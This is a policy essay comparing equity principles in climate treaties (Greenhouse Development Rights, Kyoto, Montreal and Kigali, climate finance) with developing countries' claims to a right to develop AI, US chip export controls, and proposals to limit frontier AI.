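Müller and Mahadeva (2013), in *The Oxford Approach*, propose a different measure of ability to pay. They start with a country's GDP and adjust it for average income, so that a dollar counts for more in a richer country. Then they subtract a poverty allowance that grows with the number of poor people and the depth of their poverty. A country whose result is negative pays nothing. They treat responsibility for past emissions as a separate factor to combine with this one.

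In the Greenhouse Development Rights method, the depth of a country's poverty doesn't affect its capacity. If the poorer half of X lived on $2,000 instead of $5,000, X's capacity would still be $500 billion. By Müller and Mahadeva's measure, X would be less able to pay, because its GDP would be lower and its poverty allowance larger. They reason that a country's duty to end poverty at home comes before its duty to share the cost of climate change.

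The two methods differ on what rich people in poor countries owe. Baer and colleagues hold that a wealthy Indian has no more claim on the atmosphere than an equally wealthy German, and that both should contribute. Müller and Mahadeva hold that the wealthy Indian's country also needs its money to help the poor. Their view is attractive if the government spends the money that way. But the allowance depends on how many poor people a country has, not on what the government does for them, so it could also protect a rich minority that pays for neither climate action nor poverty relief.

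The Greenhouse Development Rights method has a similar weakness. It calculates duties from individual incomes but assigns them to states, and Baer and colleagues accept that no treaty could force a government to divide the costs among its citizens in the same way. The government of X could raise its 17.5% with a tax on cooking fuel, which would fall mostly on people below the threshold. Baer and colleagues say this would be against the spirit of the framework, but the formula does not prevent it. A poor person's right to development then depends on her own government, which also has the main responsibility under the 1986 Declaration.

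Both methods excuse a poor country from paying for emissions cuts, but not from making them. Müller and Mahadeva say that a country with no ability to pay may refuse to bear the cost of extra climate action, but may not refuse the action itself if others pay for it. In Baer and colleagues' calculations, foreign money would pay for most of the cuts in India. Without that money, India would have to pay for those cuts itself or not make them. The climate convention already allows for this problem, since it makes what developing countries do depend on the support they receive.

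### Would any government accept it?

Baer, Fieldman and colleagues acknowledge that the framework requires more than either rich or poor countries seemed ready to accept, though they hoped it might be "fair enough" to end the deadlock. Rich countries would have to pay for large emissions cuts abroad, and developing countries would have to accept that they too can be asked to pay for some.

The 2008 report presents this as realism more than as a moral appeal. Rich countries cannot stabilise the climate without poor ones, and poor ones will not join if doing so threatens their development. If both claims are true, they rule out an agreement that poor countries see as a threat. But they do not show that the United States would gain from an agreement in which it paid a third of the cost, so by the test of International Paretianism it might still refuse. Baer and colleagues do not calculate each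 country's gains from a safer climate.

They conceded that the change they wanted was "politically impossible" in 2008, and proposed a trust-building period of a few years, ending by about 2015. During it, rich countries would accept binding cuts and pay for cuts elsewhere, while developing countries acted voluntarily. Kartha, Baer and colleagues (2009), in *The Greenhouse Development Rights framework*, likewise suggested using the method first to set commitments for industrialised countries and later extending it to the world. In March 2009 South Africa showed negotiators in Bonn several ways of dividing cuts among developed countries, including a modified version of the RCI, according to the project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights.

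The Paris Agreement instead let each state choose its own contribution. The framework's designers had already suggested using it to judge what countries offered, and this became its main use. According to Greenhouse Development Rights, the index is now the basis of two online tools. The Climate Equity Reference Calculator shows what each country would owe under equity settings the user chooses. The Climate Equity Pledge Scorecard compares national pledges with fair shares calculated by the same method.

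As in 2008, the designers do not claim that any one set of obligations is the only correct one. The tools let users choose the settings, so people who disagree about the weights or the start year can see how much each choice matters. A government can also look for settings that favour it, and the site warns that some settings are arguably inconsistent with the climate convention. But critics can then point to the settings the government chose, which is harder when it simply declares its pledge fair.

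The website also describes the right to development differently than the 2008 report does, as "the right of all countries" to give their citizens sustainable living standards "equivalent to those available to the citizens of any other country". This right belongs to nations and goes much further than escaping poverty, so a threshold of $7,500 would not protect it. If people in X had no duty to pay until they earned more than $17,500, which is still less than half of what people earn in Y, X's RCI would be zero and Y would bear the whole burden.

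## What happened when developing countries got looser limits?

No treaty uses the Greenhouse Development Rights formula, but two treaties give developing countries looser limits. Under the Kyoto Protocol, these countries had no emissions limits. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, their limits start later and a fund helps pay for meeting them. In the climate talks, rich countries have also promised money, which arrived late and on disputed terms.

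### Kyoto and the US Senate

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed a resolution proposed by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes for it and none against. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for signing a climate agreement. The agreement could not seriously harm the American economy, and if it gave developed countries new commitments, it also had to give developing countries "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period.

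The first condition called for a commitment to "limit or reduce" emissions, so a ceiling on the growth of China's emissions might have been enough. China did not have to cut as much as the United States, or to cut at all. But in Berlin in 1995, the parties had already ruled out any new commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, where ratification needs a two-thirds majority.

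In March 2001 President Bush told four senators that he opposed Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy (The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001)). The 80 percent apparently referred to population. The Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi objected in its reply, *Look who's talking!*, that these "population centres" contributed very little to emissions. In a later speech, Bush said that the rest of the world produced 80% of greenhouse gases (The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2001)). That figure includes emissions from Europe, Japan and Russia, which all had Kyoto targets.

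The United States probably would not have ratified the treaty even without the exemption. In the same letter, Bush rejected mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from American power plants, mainly because they would raise electricity prices. China's obligations had no bearing on that decision. The exemption gave the treaty's opponents a strong argument, but the cost alone might have been enough for Bush to reject it.

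Three other rich countries later made the same argument, that the largest emitters had no limits. Canada withdrew from the Protocol in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the period after 2012. Canada also had another reason to leave, because it was far above its own target.

### Growth in the exempt countries

On standard estimates, China emitted about 3.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1997 and nearly 10 billion in 2012, when Kyoto's first targets expired. China's rise made up more than half of the world's increase. India's emissions roughly doubled, to about 2 billion tonnes. The senators had warned that developing countries' emissions could pass those of the OECD countries as early as 2015, and they did so before 2010.

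Most of this growth would probably have happened anyway. China was building cities, steelworks and power stations, and it had a lot of coal. The United States had no binding limit either, but its emissions fell slightly between 1997 and 2012, so the lack of a limit does not by itself make emissions grow.

The parties to the climate convention had accepted that developing countries' share of emissions would grow, so any limit China agreed to in 1997 would have been well above its current emissions. It might have had no effect for some years, like Russia's limit. But China's emissions grew much faster after 2002 than forecasters had expected, and a limit based on their forecasts could have started to restrict China within a few years. It is impossible to know whether China would then have cut its emissions, bought allowances or left the treaty.

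### How much production moved?

An exemption can also add to emissions through leakage, which happens when a restricted activity moves to places where the restriction does not apply. If climate policy makes steel more expensive to produce in Germany, German carmakers may buy it from China instead.

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) looked for this in trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. For each trade flow, it estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, including earlier steps such as generating electricity. It then compared how these flows changed after countries ratified binding Kyoto targets.

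Countries that ratified may have differed from the others in ways that also affect trade. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled for any change in a country in a given year, such as a recession or a new government, that affected its trade with all partners alike. They also controlled for lasting differences between pairs of countries. They could then test whether trade changed more between a country with a target and one without than between two countries that both had targets or both lacked them.

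They found that when a country had a target, the emissions from making the goods it imported from a country without one were about 8% higher than they would otherwise have been. The increase was clear in eight of the twelve industries, where it ranged from 8% to 24%, and it was largest in industries such as basic metals and paper. In textiles and leather, these emissions fell.

The average effect depends on the method. Comparing averages from before and after ratification gives 10%, while using only year-to-year changes gives 2%. Leaving out both China and the former communist countries gives 3%. All of these estimates suggest some leakage, but the 8% is less precise than it looks. The data stop in 2007, a year before the targets applied, so they capture only the effects of ratification and early policies. The method also treats every ratified target as equally strict, although some required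 hardly any cuts.

A leakage rate is the rise in emissions in exempt countries as a percentage of the cut elsewhere. The 8% is a different measure, and Aichele and Felbermayr point out that they would need to know how much Kyoto had cut domestic emissions to calculate a leakage rate. Earlier simulations mostly gave rates between 5% and 40%, though one gave 130%, which would mean that the treaty raised global emissions. In a later presentation, Felbermayr (2018) reported that Kyoto had reduced emissions within countries' borders but not their carbon footprints, which include imports. If that is right, imports offset much of those countries' domestic cuts.

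Even so, leakage through trade explains little of the growth in China's emissions. If a third of China's emissions in the mid-2000s came from making exports, and half of those exports went to countries with Kyoto targets, an 8% increase in the carbon in those exports would have added only about 1% to China's emissions. Both assumptions are probably generous, and China's emissions were rising by more than 1% every few months at the time. This estimate leaves out the effect of lower fuel demand in countries with targets, which makes fuel cheaper for everyone else.

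The exemption did more obvious harm in the market for carbon credits. Under Kyoto, rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in developing countries. Some chemical plants there that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant, could earn credits by destroying a by-product, HFC-23, which is a very strong greenhouse gas. Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* reports that producers, most of them in China, deliberately made too much HCFC-22, and made it inefficiently, to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The buyers measured each cut against what a plant would otherwise have emitted, an amount the plant's owner could raise. A national limit would have given China's government a reason to stop this, because the extra gas would have counted against the limit.

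### Montreal's delay and its fund

Unlike the climate convention's lists, the Montreal Protocol sets a numerical test for looser limits. A developing country qualified if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled chemicals, chiefly CFCs, which people used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country of 50 million people could consume just under 15,000 tonnes a year and still qualify.

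Countries that passed the test could delay meeting each limit by ten years. The gap became longer for CFCs because rich countries later moved their deadline forward. Rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had to freeze consumption in 1999 and stop by 2010.

In 1990 the parties also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it according to the scale that sets their UN dues, and it covers the "incremental costs" of compliance. If a refrigerator factory needs $5 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $2 million replacing old machines anyway, the incremental cost is $3 million. This calculation also relies on a forecast of what would otherwise have happened, but the forecast covers a single factory, which inspectors can visit.

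The Protocol makes the duties of developing countries depend on this support, much as the climate convention does. A country that cannot comply because the money has not arrived can tell the other parties, who then decide what to do before any penalty procedure starts.

By 2010 developing countries had stopped almost all reported use of CFCs, but there were violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

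### A baseline set in the future

Many manufacturers replaced the older chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce HFCs as well. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* lists the limits, which apply to production and consumption.

| Group | Baseline for HFCs | First limit | Last limit |
|---|---|---|---|
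| Developed countries | Average of 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Average of 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut in 2045 |
| Ten mostly hot countries, including India and Saudi Arabia | Average of 2024–2026, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut in 2047 |

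Russia and four other former Soviet states have slightly different terms. HFCs were replacing chemicals called HCFCs. Countries that still used HCFCs would need more HFCs as they switched, so each baseline includes an allowance for that.

When the parties met, the baseline years for rich countries had already passed, so nobody could change what had happened in them, but those for developing countries were still four to ten years away. The Centre for Science and Environment's *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), an appeal to negotiators during the talks, described one group around China that wanted 2020–2022 and another around India that wanted 2024–2026. It accused rich countries of quibbling over the years.

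The choice of baseline years mattered a lot because extra output in those years raises every later limit. Suppose a country in China's group makes an extra 30 units of HFCs in each of the three baseline years. Its baseline rises by 30, so it may make 30 more units a year from 2024 to 2028, 27 more from 2029, 21 more from 2035 and 15 more from 2040. By the end of 2044, the 90 extra units will have let it make 492 more, so making the first 90 at a loss could be a good investment.

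A single company gains only if its government gives it a share of the higher limit. Companies expected to get quotas in proportion to their past sales, as they had for HCFCs, so each had a reason to outsell the others even if it didn't care about the national total.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies acted on this incentive. China makes more than 70% of the world's HFCs, according to figures from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. According to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), some producers sped up construction of HFC plants to be ready before the baseline years and compete for quotas. In 2019 they added capacity for 170,000 tonnes a year of three common HFCs. The Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times reported that from 2020 to 2022 the main producers pursued sales almost regardless of cost, with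 companies losing money on every tonne until the contest for quotas ended.

HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for China's group, and then fell. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft note for the agreement's tenth anniversary, presents the fall as an achievement because it came before any limit applied. Another possible explanation is that companies had been selling at a loss to earn quota, and stopped when extra sales no longer earned them any. The totals don't show how much each explanation contributed. World consumption of HFCs was already growing by 10–15% a year in 2016, so part of the rise before 2022 would have happened with any baseline.

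China's government restrained the race to some extent. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that the government banned new capacity for five common HFCs two years before the treaty's freeze. The ban came at the start of 2022, after two of the three baseline years were over, and companies could still produce more at their existing plants.

China's baseline turned out to be generous. Based on figures in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, China's consumption in 2023 was equivalent to 769 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 85% of its baseline. China could add about 136 million tonnes and still comply, or add 45 million tonnes and still meet the 10% cut due in 2029.

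The sales race is only one reason for this slack. The International Climate Initiative's *The 'HCFC adder' in the Kigali Amendment baseline calculation* (2021) points out that developing countries add 65% of the HCFCs they used in 2009 and 2010 to their baselines, although many have since cut their use quickly with the Multilateral Fund's help. Those countries' limits therefore include room to replace HCFCs that they have already replaced.

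Negotiators had used future baseline years before. In 1990 they based developing countries' CFC limits on average consumption from 1995 to 1997, but capped them at 0.3 kilograms per person, so a country gained nothing by raising consumption beyond that. The Kigali baselines have no such cap. India's group is still in its baseline years, which end in December 2026, and the parties will not have its figures until 2027.

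### How well have states kept to Kigali?

According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, all but one of the developed countries met their first targets, including the 40% cut in 2024. Almost all the developing countries in China's group met their freeze that year. The developed countries' result is better evidence that the treaty works, because a freeze at an inflated baseline may require no change. The secretariat serves the treaty it is describing, and much of its information comes from governments' own reports.

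Atmospheric measurements do not always match those reports. EIA notes that HFC-23 emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, and that the treaty's expert panels could not account for them with known sources. Since 2020, parties to the Kigali Amendment have had to capture and destroy this gas.

So far the Multilateral Fund has approved $172 million for the first stage of plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, an average of less than $2 million each. Some of the money pays for training technicians and customs officers. Manufacturers can already replace HFCs in many uses with other gases, including ammonia, carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons. Some of these work less well in very hot places, which is why India's group has later deadlines.

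### The climate money

Rich countries made a much larger promise on climate in Copenhagen in 2009, when they set a goal of providing and raising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, from public and private sources. They never agreed how much each would pay.

The OECD, whose count rich countries rely on, put the total at $83 billion in 2020, $90 billion in 2021 and $116 billion in 2022. By that count, rich countries met the goal two years late. Oxfam, the aid charity, valued the 2022 money at no more than $35 billion.

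Most of the gap comes from loans, which made up more than two-thirds of the public money. If a government lends $100 million on terms that save the borrower $25 million compared with a commercial loan, the OECD counts the full $100 million. Oxfam's method counts about $25 million at most, and less if only part of the project concerns the climate. Oxfam's figure is the better measure of what rich countries gave up, though the OECD's fairly reflects how much money moved, and the 2009 promise did not rule out loans.

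The baseline is also disputed. Under the climate convention, the money should be "new and additional", but the parties never agreed what it should be additional to. If a government moves $1 billion of aid from schools to solar power, its climate finance rises by $1 billion but its total aid stays the same, so the recipient may be no better off.

Before the 2024 COP29 conference in Baku, the EU wanted other large polluters that could afford it to contribute to a new climate finance goal. China and Saudi Arabia replied that only developed countries should have to pay, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Reassessing Common But Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities* (2024). The parties settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead" and developing countries free to contribute. They also called on everyone, including private investors,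 to raise the total to $1.3 trillion a year. Developing countries had wanted public funds to provide much more of that total, and India objected as soon as the chair declared the goal adopted.

Governments failed to agree on an overall political statement at COP31, in Antalya in November 2026. They had promised a year earlier to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035, but Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that they could not agree on a baseline or a clear way to track the money. The choice of baseline could change the target by about $42 billion a year. An earlier pledge was meant to bring this finance to about $40 billion a year by 2025, and tripling that gives $120 billion, the target that Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) says was left undecided. Tripling the roughly $26 billion that developing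 countries actually received in 2023 gives $78 billion.

The statement failed over fossil fuels as well as money. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text with no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. They say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Governments still adopted 46 narrower decisions, including a work programme on finance for 2027 and 2028, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The governments also noted that 119 developing countries had requested $2.8 billion from the fund for climate damage.

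### What went with compliance?

Developing countries had no emissions limits under Kyoto, so almost all the evidence of their compliance comes from the Montreal Protocol. That treaty set an end date for their exemption, and they had a fund for the extra costs and substitutes for most uses of the ozone-depleting chemicals. Kyoto gave their exemption no end date. The climate finance goal didn't include national shares for donors or an agreed way of counting contributions, and clean energy cost more than coal for much of the period.

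All three features may have helped, but three cases are too few to prove it, especially since the features appeared together in one treaty. Montreal also differed from Kyoto in other ways. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, the United States supported the treaty, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

Substitutes may also explain the other two features, the fund and the deadline. When a factory can switch gases for a few million dollars, rich countries can afford to pay for it and poor ones can accept a deadline. The later dates for hot countries fit this explanation, since negotiators allowed more time where the substitutes worked less well. If so, copying the fund and the deadline for a technology without a good substitute might produce much less compliance than Montreal did.

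## Who claims a right to develop AI, and what do they claim?

Developing countries in the climate talks wanted to keep burning coal and oil, which they already knew how to do. By contrast, most governments that want to be free to develop AI have no frontier model and few of the chips they would need to train one. No treaty limits how much computing they may use, but the best chips rely on American technology, and American law restricts who can buy them. In 2026 some governments also began to worry that a slowdown at the frontier would keep them behind permanently.

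### Export controls on chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. Its broadest rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, sorted countries into tiers. BIS described the aim as "responsible diffusion". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Japan, France and Canada, were exempt, about 120 countries faced caps, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips at all. The middle tier included India, Brazil and Poland. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run or modify the model needs them.

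The caps never applied, because the Trump administration said on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that US partners and allies had also protested. The government's objection about innovation did not depend on whether the capped countries had any right to the chips.

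BIS formally abolished the tiers and the control on weights only in November 2026, with a new rule that took effect on the 19th. Suppliers already needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS can add other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

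A licence requirement still allows chip exports, but a government planning a national data centre can't be sure that Washington will approve them, and it may have to commit money before it finds out.

In the five added countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent company don't need a licence, although their suppliers must report the shipments. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one built data centres next to each other, only the Malaysian company would have to wait for its supplier to get a licence. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data-centre boom fell by nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. A one-day fall reflects investors' fears and can't establish what Malaysia will lose, but the country has a lot at stake. It has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) of data-centre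 investment since 2021.

The rule also covers computing that companies rent abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide companies based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip capacity. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold. Running at 40% of their top speed for three months, those chips could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half of what DeepSeek-R1 took. A run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need more than 30,000 H100s running at the same speed for the same time.

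The restricted countries are Macau and the states under American arms embargoes. The list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of an arms embargo. Few if any Congolese companies would try to rent 750 advanced AI chips today, but their government would have to get the embargo changed before they could rent on the same terms as companies in most other countries.

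### Calls to slow the frontier

The UN General Assembly met in September 2026 after several safety breaches at AI companies. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022 (The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)). At a Security Council session, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, urged governments to manage the technology together.

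Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026), they ask for tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and suggest exploring an international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. Neither country has a frontier developer, so states without one do not all oppose limits. Both were also among the 18 allies that the January 2025 rule would have exempted.

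None of these requests would by itself stop a latecomer from training a frontier model, but some governments fear that the states and companies already at the frontier would write the tests and decide who passes. The proposed ceilings on training compute would restrict latecomers more directly, but no government has adopted them.

### Five things a state might claim

Governments that claim a right to AI can mean quite different things. The table separates five claims by what a state would need and what could prevent it.

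| Claim | What the state would need | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| To use AI | Access to existing models, electricity and internet connections | Providers refusing to serve the country, or high prices |
| To adapt AI | Models with public weights, data in local languages and some chips | Controls on weights |
| To regulate AI | Legal authority, people who can test models, and a say in international standards | Rules that other states write alone |
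| To build national models | Enough chips and skilled staff to train models for its own purposes | Chip licences |
| To train frontier AI | Tens of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of money | Chip licences or a ceiling on training compute |

A national model doesn't have to be a frontier model. A government might want one that handles Hindi well or runs on servers it controls, even if it isn't as good as the best American model. France and Canada already have companies that train models below the frontier.

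A state making any of these claims may want other states not to interfere, for example by blocking its chip purchases. It may also want their help, such as money for a data centre. Developing countries got some of both in the climate treaties. An AI exporter could fully respect a claim to non-interference and still leave a poor country without chips, because the country could not afford them.

### What governments said in September

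India made the most explicit claim to build national models. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including through "the development of its own models". He added that this should be consistent with each nation's goals and priorities. He did not mention the frontier. His words could cover a frontier model trained in India with 10^26 FLOP, or a much smaller model for Indian languages. The only limits he named were the nation's own aims, so it is unclear whether he would accept an international safety limit.

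Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously but told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Jahangir and Hendrix take him to mean that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control access to the technology. On that reading, he was mainly defending the ability to use AI. He may also have meant that a slowdown should not permanently restrict who can build it. Even then, he would be objecting to a regime that favours the states already ahead, and a limit that applied equally to everyone could address his objection.

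Nigeria sounded more hostile to limits. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. But his examples were healthcare, education, agriculture, government and productivity, all uses of AI that a country can pursue with models others have trained. The phrase "technological future" may cover more than that, but the quoted passage contains no claim about training.

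Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI would affect every state, and so must have "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, likewise wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules for developing and deploying AI. Both claims are about who makes the rules, and a state that took part could still be outvoted and face a strict limit on training.

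Two members of the Congolese government made different claims within days of each other. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed UN fund for building AI skills and capacity, which is a request for help with using and adapting AI. The foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, went further at the Security Council, saying that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or merely receive standards they had too little part in writing. She claimed a role in both design and regulation, but did not say what her country should be able to design.

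Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, made a similar complaint about data centres, which use a lot of land, water and energy. According to the Indian news agency IANS, he said countries of the Global South must become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets". Less than two months later, the United States added Malaysia to the countries that need chip licences and exempted American companies operating there. This may make it easier for Malaysia to host American data centres than to equip its own, which is close to what he warned against.

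Other governments asked mainly for practical support. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access, while Laos wanted AI to build local technical capacity. South Korea proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, came closest to defending unrestricted development. He objected that government control of innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". But he was defending people and companies against governments, including their own, and did not claim that Argentina was owed a frontier model or help in building one. His argument applies equally to an American developer facing a new safety law and to an Argentine start-up.

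### China and equal rights

China uses the language of equal rights more than any other large AI power. Its government's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, states that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) contrasts this with an American policy of deregulating to preserve the country's lead.

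"Develop" could include training frontier models, so this wording goes further than most of the speeches in New York. But an equal right to develop AI is compatible with limits. If all states accepted the same ceiling on training, they would still have equal rights, just as drivers do under the same speed limit. An agreement that let only the United States and China train above the ceiling would be much harder to reconcile with China's position.

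China also has its own reasons for using this language. It is an early state and the main target of American chip controls, so it gains if other countries see those controls as an offence against equality. When BIS released the November rule, the Chinese foreign ministry called it economic coercion. Latecomers have reason to ask whether China would still support the principle of equality if the limits favoured China, though China's interest in the principle doesn't make it wrong.

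### What the claimants took from climate

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly that AI and the climate crisis were "chapters of the same story, the story of power", and that developing countries should have an equal voice in both. President Trump also compared the two, but to dismiss both dangers as exaggerated.

Two networks of civil-society groups had already called for international AI cooperation to adopt the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The Global Digital Justice Forum, with 45 organisations, and the Global South Alliance, with 26, did so in a joint statement in July 2026, before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they argued that a few companies control data and AI in ways that disadvantage developing countries in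 trade, tax and intellectual property. They wanted global commitments to pay for "regenerative, locally-led AI infrastructures and models in the South", as quoted by Lean.

The networks therefore used CBDR mainly to claim support. In the climate treaties, the principle also divides a duty to limit something harmful, but the statement's passage on CBDR does not say how states should divide a duty to restrain AI. Elsewhere, the networks did ask for restraint, including a worldwide moratorium on AI systems that gravely threaten human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. They also wanted developers to follow the precautionary principle, which would be hard to combine with an unlimited right to build.

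The networks argued that the South should get support because it contributes to AI. They pointed out that its people do badly paid work that AI companies need to train their models, and that the South supplies minerals, land, energy and water. The blame reading of CBDR is about contributions to a shared danger, whereas the networks' complaint would stand even if AI were perfectly safe. It is a good argument for better pay and a share of the gains, but it doesn't show who should bear the burden of limiting frontier AI.

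The networks also proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would give researchers and innovators from developing countries access to publicly funded computing through a network of research centres with a central hub. A shared facility could meet some of the demand for large-scale computing without every state having to build its own.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* applies the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to duties as well as support. It is a report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to the Chinese government. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led the work, though the writing group came from Chinese institutions. The report calls for protecting "the rights of all countries to equally develop and utilize AI". Each country's duties would depend on its level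 of development, its technological capacity and the maturity of its institutions for governing AI. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, and those affected by the models would be able to supervise them. An appendix cites as precedents the climate convention's CBDR and trade rules that give developing countries special treatment.

This is close to the capability reading, since past training runs don't count. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give no formula or thresholds, and their criteria can conflict. If a lower-middle-income country trained a frontier model, it would have light duties based on its income but heavy ones based on its technology. Light duties would also be harder to defend for AI than for emissions, because one badly controlled model might do serious damage abroad, whereas a single coal plant adds very little to global warming.

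The report supports an equal but not absolute right to develop AI. It proposes emergency procedures that would let states jointly suspend hazardous research, stop dangerous deployments and restrict the spread of technology. It also calls for international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms. A latecomer that relied on the report to demand equal access would also have reason to accept some limits on training.

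The South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, asked for similar help without invoking climate law in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wants money for AI infrastructure, mandatory technology sharing, open-source models, control for countries over how others use their data, and room for each country to regulate in its own way. It complained that most developing countries lack the capabilities to "build, govern and benefit from AI", and so treated building AI as something countries should be able to do. It did not say how advanced that AI should be.

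### The case for restriction

The US government defends its chip rules on national security grounds. BIS (2026) said in its press release on the November rule that companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. It also said that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, so the government accepts that other countries should use AI, at least as customers.

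Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave a fuller defence in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He said the four Southeast Asian countries had been major hubs for chips bound for China, or for computing that Chinese developers rented. He cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. He found Brazil harder to explain, but suggested its growing computing capacity and weaker rules on disclosing company ownership might be the reason. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) reports that the rule describes all five countries as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to China or Macau.

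If Moonshot did train the model in Thailand, the old controls had a serious gap, and a government that thinks Chinese frontier models threaten its security has reason to close it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead take such gaps as evidence against controls, which they say have not effectively limited the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. The Kimi K3 case can't settle this, because it doesn't show how much China would have achieved without the controls. Fedasiuk himself said the new rule would depend on enforcement.

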